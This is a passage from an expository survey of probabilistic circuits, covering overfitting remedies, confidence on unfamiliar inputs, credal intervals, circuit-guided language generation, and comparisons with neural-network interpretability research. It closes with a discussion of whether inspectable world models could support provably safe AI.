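Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, trained a circuit on 5 per cent of an artificial dataset. Its fit to the training data kept improving while its fit to other records got worse. The sharpness of the solution, which is the curvature of the log-likelihood as the weights change, rose at the same time. This is expensive to compute exactly for a neural network. A circuit's output is linear in each single weight, so one pass up and one pass down give its sharpness for a record:

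sum over all links of (flow / weight)²

The flow is the same quantity used in pruning. If the child with weight 0.001 fully accounts for its record, its link contributes (1 / 0.001)², or a million, to the sum. For the approved applicant from group 1 with a stable income, the loan circuit's link to P1 contributes only (0.837 / 0.6)², or about 1.9.

Penalising sharpness during training shifts weight towards rarely used children. With a penalty setting of 0.1, the formula of Suresh and colleagues would give a child that receives 1 per cent of the flow a weight of about 3.4 per cent. On 20 benchmark datasets, the penalty improved the average fit to test data by 7.1 per cent when the circuits trained on a hundredth of the records. With a twentieth of the records, the average improvement was 2.2 per cent, although the fit got worse on nine datasets. With half or all of the records, the penalty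 made the average fit slightly worse. These averages do not show what happens to small groups, which may have few records even in a large dataset.

A circuit's structure can overfit, just as its weights can. Yang, Gala and Peharz (2023), in *Bayesian Structure Scores for Probabilistic Circuits*, score a structure by the probability it gives the training data, averaged over all possible weights rather than calculated only at the best-fitting ones. Suppose a lender approves 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from another. Giving each group its own approval rate improves the best fit. But if we treat every rate as equally plausible in advance, the average probability of these decisions is 1 in 3.9 million with one shared rate and 1 in 5.3 million with two, so the simpler structure scores higher. With 60 of 100 and 40 of 100 approved, separate rates score about nine times as high as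 a shared rate.

On 20 benchmark datasets, this method produced circuits competitive with the best available, without setting aside any records for tuning. But the average over all weights is tractable only for deterministic circuits.

### Confidence on unfamiliar records

A circuit that performs well on familiar applicants can still be confidently wrong about strange ones. Suppose approved applicants' incomes follow a bell curve around 40,000 pounds and refused applicants' a bell curve around 25,000, both with a standard deviation of 5,000, and the two decisions are equally common. A clerk types 250,000 instead of 25,000. This income is 42 standard deviations above the average for approved applicants and 45 above the average for refused ones. It is extremely unlikely under either curve, but more than 10⁵⁶ times as likely under the curve for approved applicants. The circuit therefore gives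 approval a probability of almost 1, because dividing by the total probability of the record removes the evidence that the record is strange.

In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) trained a circuit to read the digits in photographs of house numbers, then showed it unrelated photographs. They counted an image as unfamiliar if the circuit's probabilities were spread widely enough across the digits. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of the house numbers, the circuit flagged only 24 per cent of the images from LSUN, a collection of scenes.

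Their remedy is based on dropout, which deletes links at random and measures how much the output changes. Neural networks need many random passes for this, but a circuit can compute the mean and variance of its output in one pass upwards. If each of the two links at the loan circuit's root has a 10 per cent chance of deletion, the probability of an approved applicant from group 1 with a stable income has a mean of 0.9 × 0.1032 = 0.093. Its variance is

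0.9 × 0.1 × (0.0864² + 0.0168²) = 0.0007

which is a standard deviation of 0.026. In circuits where nodes share children, the program also has to track how the children vary together, or ignore this as an approximation.

The table shows the area under the curve of the share of unfamiliar images flagged, across all thresholds. Higher is better.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
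| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit with one-pass dropout | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit with 100 random passes | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Simple neural network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Simple neural network with random passes | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |

Without dropout, the circuit did worse than a simple neural network but better than LeNet, another neural network. The one-pass method helped a great deal but still made many mistakes. At a mid-range threshold, it rejected 13.2 per cent of the house numbers and accepted 10.2 per cent of the LSUN images. The variance also depends on a deletion rate that the developer chooses, so it can serve as a warning but not as a margin of error for the circuit's answer.

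### Intervals from credal circuits

An auditor may prefer a range of answers to a single one. In *Credal Sum-Product Networks*, Mauá, Cozman and colleagues (2017) let the weights of each sum node vary within a set, so one graph represents many circuits. Computing the lowest or highest probability of a partial description still takes only one upward pass, using the weights that minimize or maximize each sum node's output.

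Conditional probabilities are harder to bound. Suppose the loan circuit's weight on P1 can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. The probability of being in group 0 and approved then ranges from 0.379 to 0.437, and the probability of being in group 0 ranges from 0.575 to 0.625. Dividing the lowest numerator by the highest denominator, and the highest by the lowest, gives an approval rate for group 0 between 0.61 and 0.76. This range is too wide because each division combines values from two different weights. When the numerator and denominator use the same weight, the rate stays between 0.66 and 0.70. Mauá and colleagues prove that finding such exact limits is NP-hard in general. For questions about one variable, the limits can be found in polynomial time if no internal node has more than one parent, as in the trees that LearnSPN builds.

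For group 1, the same weights give an approval rate between 0.355 and 0.408. Even the lower limit is almost two standard errors above the observed rate of 0.31, so an error of this size in the root's weights does not explain the mismatch well.

Mauá and colleagues also used weight sets to judge individual classifications of handwritten digits. They measured how far all the weights could move towards arbitrary values before the predicted digit might change. The median was 0.0363 for correct predictions and 0.0029 for wrong ones. A simpler measure, the gap between the two highest probabilities, barely separated correct predictions from wrong ones, with medians of 0.0909 and 0.0880. The dataset had only 700 images, half of them used for testing. Because the circuits were right 99.31 per cent of the time, each test had two or three errors to detect. Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (2018),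 in *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness*, used the weight-based measure to pass unreliable cases to another classifier.

These intervals allow for errors in the weights but not in the structure. If each coin in the exclusive-or circuit can have any probability between 0.45 and 0.55, the interval for P(C=1 | A=1, B=1) is also 0.45 to 0.55, which still excludes the true answer of 0.

### Circuits distilled from language models

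Circuits that steer language models offer an unusual chance to measure the distance to the truth, because the "world" they describe is another model. A language model writes text one token at a time. If the text must mention snow, the right probability for each next token is proportional to

(the language model's probability for the token) × (the probability that the rest of the text will then satisfy the constraint)

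The second factor is a sum over every possible continuation, which is intractable for a language model. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) present GeLaTo, a system that replaces this sum with the exact answer from a hidden Markov model. They trained the hidden Markov model, which has 4,096 states, on text from GPT-2 large. They fitted it by maximum likelihood, which reduces its divergence from GPT-2 large as far as training can.

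Suppose the language model gives "The" a probability of 0.8 as the first word and "Outside" 0.2. The hidden Markov model gives a 5 per cent chance that a text starting with "The" will mention snow, and 20 per cent for "Outside". Both products are 0.04, so the system picks each word half the time. If the chances of mentioning snow under the language model itself were 5 and 10 per cent, the system should have picked "The" two thirds of the time. The finished text will mention snow even if the hidden Markov model's estimates are wrong, because any token that makes the constraint impossible gets a probability of 0.

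Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, extended the method to many more constraints in a system called Ctrl-G. Ctrl-G represents each constraint as a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the text and tracks progress towards meeting the constraint. For the phrase "gets cold", the automaton needs three states: no progress, just read "gets", and phrase found. Working backwards from the last token, Ctrl-G computes the chance of success for every pair of a hidden state and an automaton state, the same kind of pairing used to multiply two circuits.

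Both systems satisfied every constraint on CommonGen, a benchmark in which models must write sentences containing given words. This does not show that the hidden Markov model resembles GPT-2. Zhang, Kung and colleagues point out that if we replace all of the hidden Markov model's non-zero probabilities with 1, the method only rules out impossible tokens. The constraints still hold, but the text gets worse. A program that worked this way met a requirement to end with "in the park" by adding the phrase to an unrelated sentence.

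The quality of the text is better evidence. As GeLaTo's hidden Markov model fitted GPT-2's text more closely during training, its sentences overlapped more with human-written ones. But the plotted results give only the hidden Markov model's likelihood, so they show that the divergence shrank but not how large it was. One could measure it by drawing texts from GPT-2 and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. This is impossible with a lender's records because nobody knows the applicants' true probabilities.

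There are reasons to expect a substantial gap. Zhao and colleagues, comparing circuits with Transformers, note that a hidden Markov model's prediction is a weighted average of its states' fixed token distributions. A token can therefore get a probability above one half only if at least one state gives it such a probability, and each state can do this for at most one token. With 4,096 states, at most 4,096 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can ever get a probability above one half. With a Transformer-style output layer in place of the average, a small hidden Markov model matched a two-layer Transformer on the Penn Treebank, but a gap remained on a larger collection of Wikipedia text. This change also removes the mixture form that makes exact answers possible.

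Later systems add further approximations. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* uses GPT-2 itself to encode the text so far, and trains separate surrogate models for different tasks, so a good likelihood for one is no evidence about the others. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) steers towards attributes of meaning, which a classifier scores between 0 and 1. An arbitrary neural classifier would make the calculation intractable again, so the classifier needs a suitable structure. The resulting probability is exact for the hidden Markov model and the classifier together, but either could be wrong.

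An auditor can check the hidden Markov model's estimate of how often the language model will satisfy a constraint by having the language model finish a text many times and counting how often it does. If it satisfies the constraint one time in ten, 1,000 continuations will usually give the rate to within two percentage points. Constraints that the language model rarely satisfies need far more continuations.

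## Comparing the parts of a circuit with modules in a neural network

An auditor who finds that a circuit gives the wrong approval rate for group 1 will want to know which part to repair. Repairs are easiest in a modular system, where each part does one job and an engineer can replace it without affecting the others. Circuits look modular because each product node divides its variables into separate groups, a property called decomposability. This property does not guarantee several of the things researchers test for when they look for modules in neural networks.

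### Repairing one part of the loan circuit

Decomposability guarantees that the parts under a product node share no observed variables. In a smooth circuit, this limits the effect of an edit. If we replace a sub-circuit with a different distribution over the same variables, the joint distribution of all the other variables does not change, because the sub-circuit still outputs 1 when we sum out its variables.

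In the earlier example, the lender's new files showed that 31 per cent of group 1 got a loan, while the circuit gave 38 per cent. The auditor can make the circuit match by changing one number, the probability of approval under P2, from 0.2 to 0.1. The table shows how this changes the approval rates, in per cent.

| Applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, stable income | 53.8 | 49.4 |
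| Group 1, no stable income | 23.5 | 14.0 |
| Group 0, stable income | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| Group 0, no stable income | 41.8 | 35.5 |

As guaranteed, the number of applicants in each row stays the same. But the rate for group 0 applicants without a stable income falls by six points, although the auditor had found nothing wrong with it. In P2, group, income and approval are independent. That independence doesn't hold overall, only within a hidden context that includes members of both groups, so P2 is not a part for group 1.

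Decomposability doesn't show which part is at fault, either. Lowering the probability of approval under P1 from 0.8 to about 0.57 would also give group 1 a rate of 31 per cent, but it would reduce the rate for group 0 from 68 to 49 per cent.

In larger circuits, several parents often share a sub-circuit, which makes it harder to repair one part without affecting others. If young and old applicants share one sub-circuit for income and approval, an edit meant for young applicants also changes how the circuit models old ones. In circuits with dense blocks, a product node can have 256 parents, and two such layers can give a node 65,536 contexts. The auditor could copy the sub-circuit and edit only the copy, but doing this everywhere would remove the sharing that keeps the circuit small.

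A node's scope helps somewhat in interpreting it. Vergari and colleagues describe a circuit as a neural network in which every hidden unit is labeled with its scope, the list of inputs it covers. Near the root of an image circuit, however, the scope may include almost every pixel, so it is little help in working out what the node does. Many nodes also share the same scope. Their largest circuit for handwritten letters has 48,549 nodes but only 2,159 different scopes, about 22 nodes for each. P1 and P2 also have the same scope, though they describe opposite kinds of applicant.

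### Clusters of connections

Most neural networks lack even these labels, because a unit a few layers up can usually depend on every input. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for modules in the connections instead. They treated a trained network as a graph, using the absolute value of each weight as the strength of that link, and divided the neurons into clusters with a standard algorithm. A good division keeps most of the link strength inside the clusters. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the neurons again, to check whether the clusters came from the arrangement of the weights or only from their sizes.

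Trained networks are often more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but not by much. In one test, the researchers trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, using dropout, and pruned away 90 per cent of the weights. All ten were more clusterable than every one of their 320 shuffled copies. With ten clusters, however, an average of 67 per cent of a cluster's link strength was still in links leading outside it, compared with 74 per cent after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of this work, had called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

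The test considers only weights, so it can't show that a cluster has a function. Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things, and tested this on pairs of digits placed side by side. Some networks had to add two unrelated digits, which favours processing each half separately, while others were given the same digit twice. The adding networks were more clusterable than the others relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms, so the result only weakly supports the idea.

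The loan circuit would do extremely well on this test. One cluster contains P1, its input nodes and the root, and the other contains P2 and its input nodes. If each link into a product node has a strength of 1, only about 6 per cent of a cluster's link strength leads outside it, on average. Yet both clusters cover all three variables, and the repair to P2 changed the approval rate in every row of the table. A division by connections can therefore be almost perfect without separating the variables or the effects of an edit.

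### Deleting parts of the weights

A more demanding approach is to identify which parts a network needs for a given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any input. The method worked on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that a successor made the approach more practical by using simpler components and training a function to predict which of them matter for each input.

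*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied another version of the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. For every token, the trained function marks most of the pieces as unimportant. The marking passes the test if deleting those pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the model's output.

Deleting all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would be too easy a test. Two pieces might cancel each other out, so removing both would be harmless even though removing only one would change the output. A decomposition could also pass by having a separate piece for each training text, which would reproduce the outputs without revealing how the network works. Those pieces would interfere with one another if some of the supposedly unimportant ones stayed in place.

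The decomposition has 9,972 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text. Keeping only the pieces marked as having any importance raises the loss on new text from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Deleting a random selection of the unimportant pieces, rather than all of them, gives a loss of 2.84.

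So far, the pieces behave like modules under random deletions, but a search for the most harmful deletions does far more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered outputs is 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can combine tiny effects that never matter in practice. They also say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

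Ordinary circuits are much easier to test in this way. Their weights are never negative, so deleting links can never raise the probability of a record, and no two parts can cancel each other out. The worst combination is therefore to delete every permitted link at once, which takes one pass to check. In a deterministic circuit, we can delete any combination of links to children that are zero for a record without changing the record's probability. In the loan circuit, which isn't deterministic, deleting P2 lowers the probability of an approved applicant from group 1 with a stable income from 0.1032 to 0.0864. Conditional probabilities need more care even in ordinary circuits, because they are ratios, and deleting links can raise or lower a ratio.

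The parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found do not match the network's built-in divisions. Transformers move information between positions with units called attention heads, which researchers have often studied one at a time. In this model, a single pair of parts directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Product nodes could mislead a reader in a similar way, because the most visible boundaries in a circuit may not separate different functions.

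When the researchers varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times its usual value, the decomposition always used between 6,500 and 7,000, counted in a slightly different way. This suggests that the pieces reflect something in the network. The number of sum nodes in a circuit, by contrast, often reflects the block size the developer chose or the amount of training data.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited by hand a part that was active when the model was about to finish an emoticon, so that the model would add an "o", as in ":o". For comparison, they retrained a small add-on to the same weights. Retraining on ten examples changed the model's predictions for nearby text less than the manual edit did, but changed its predictions for other text more. Retraining on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both kinds of text, even though the edited part had a clear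 function. The researchers say that they chose a favourable case and used the first editing technique they tried.

### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to take apart, rather than analysing a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing more and more of the weights in ordinary Transformers to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The "circuits" in the title are small subnetworks that perform particular tasks, and unlike probabilistic circuits, they are not built from sums and products of probabilities.

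They tested 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest subnetwork that could still do it when every other unit was frozen at its average value. These subnetworks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary Transformers with the same overall loss. Deleting only the subnetwork severely harmed performance on its task, so the subnetworks were necessary as well as sufficient.

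The subnetwork for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine links. One unit detects quotation marks, another records whether a mark is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 links to the rest of the network, so 32 are not used for this task. The components may well have other functions too, and Gao and colleagues found that some nodes have more than one meaning on ordinary code.

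Their best evidence of understanding is a correct prediction about another subnetwork, which determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that it would fail on long lists because the extra tokens dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on them. An auditor could ask for the same kind of evidence about a circuit. Someone who claims that P1 means "secure applicants" should be able to use that claim to predict how the circuit treats applicants they haven't yet examined.

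The researchers took about a day to work out each subnetwork, and they chose three that looked simple. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues say that it is still hard to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and that these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of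 all positions and keep working on new text.

In two sparse models, 15.0 and 9.6 per cent of the non-zero weights had a reliable rule by the strictest version of this test, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent. Sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in each sparse model still failed the strict test. A rule that passes also explains only when a weight matters, not what it does. In a probabilistic circuit, the flow through a link shows exactly when that link matters, for every record, although someone still has to describe the pattern in words.

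### Fixed and flexible routes

Attention lets a Transformer combine different variables for different inputs, so it is harder to tell from the weights which variables are combined than it is in a circuit, where the combinations are fixed. Zhao and colleagues measured the drawbacks of fixing them.

They generated two kinds of artificial sequence. In one, each random token is followed immediately by a copy of itself. In the other, the second half repeats the first. They then trained circuits with two vtrees, one that pairs neighbouring tokens and one that pairs each token with its distant copy. The table gives the loss per token (lower is better).

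| Model | Neighbouring copies | Distant copies |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit that pairs neighbours | 3.158 | 6.297 |
| Circuit that pairs distant tokens | 6.283 | 3.144 |
| Transformer | 3.018 | 3.018 |

A circuit with the right vtree almost matches the Transformer, but one with the wrong vtree doesn't learn the copying at all. About half the tokens in the first dataset are random, so a model that didn't learn the copying would have roughly twice the loss of a perfect model, and the mismatched circuit does no better than that. This is the same problem as with the lender's form and its copy, where separating the matching answers made the circuit enormous.

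The figures for distant copies are harder to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, this test scored only the second half of each sequence, where every token is a copy and a perfect model would have almost no loss. The Transformer's loss of 3.018 makes more sense if the score covered the whole sequence.

Zhao and colleagues also gave Transformers fixed routes, to check whether fixed routes raise the loss only in circuits. On a mixture of the two datasets, the loss was 3.077 with free attention, 3.312 with fixed local routes and 3.154 with fixed distant routes. The result for local routes varied by 0.461 between runs, so its difference from free attention could be chance. On the Penn Treebank, the loss was 3.818 with free attention, 3.827 with local routes and 3.871 with distant routes. Zhao and colleagues call the advantage of free attention substantial, but on this real text, fixed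 routes raised the loss by only 0.009 when they were local.

The way a model produces its output also matters. A hidden Markov model does better with a Transformer-style output in place of its average of token distributions. Zhao and colleagues also tested the reverse and found that forcing a Transformer to average fixed distributions made it worse. On the larger collection of Wikipedia text, the altered hidden Markov model beat the altered Transformer. The hidden Markov model improved partly because the new output layer roughly doubles its number of parameters, but the comparison between the two Transformers doesn't have this problem.

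Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about fixed routes comes mainly from artificial data and that their theory concerns worst cases. They also say that nobody yet knows how to train circuits that make good use of several vtrees. The output experiments are more awkward for an auditor, because the average is one of the things that limit the model's performance, and we need it to read a hidden state as a kind of case with its own probabilities.

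### Would a structured world model be easier to inspect?

These comparisons are relevant to AI safety. Peharz writes that an intelligent system needs a model of the world, which may be explicit, like a set of logical axioms, or implicit in the weights of a neural network. Some researchers hope that explicit models would let people check a powerful system's assumptions before relying on it.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) proposes using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then extracting what they have learned into a form one can prove theorems about. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and others, 2024) divides the task into a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. Circuits suit part of this plan well. If a small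 circuit described the effects of a lending policy, a verifier could compute the exact probability of an unacceptable outcome without anyone reading the nodes.

But the proof would be only as good as the world model, so someone still has to judge whether the model is right. Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), warns that a world model learned from scratch could be an enormous collection of unlabelled entries. A person could see every entry and link without knowing what the entries stand for. A sum node with 4,096 hidden states has this problem. Scopes partly address it by tying each node to named variables, but only if the names mean something. A scope of "income and approval" narrows down what a node can be about far more than "tokens 5 to 12" does.

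The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) argues that the large matrices in neural networks may be about as easy to understand as we could hope for, because they are simple and uniform, and tools developed for one network can work on the next. An equally capable system made of many specialised parts might be harder to understand.

Large circuits, like neural networks, consist mostly of matrices, which weakens the contrast this debate depends on. The links between states in the 4,096-state text model form a single matrix of 16.8 million weights, and the whole model has over three times as many weights as the Transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The hope for inspectable world models therefore looks reasonable for circuits with a few dozen named variables and perhaps a few hundred nodes, but Byrnes's objection seems stronger for circuits that model text or images. None of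 these studies attempted the same repair on a circuit and an equally accurate neural network, which would be a fairer test of whether the circuit's structure helps.
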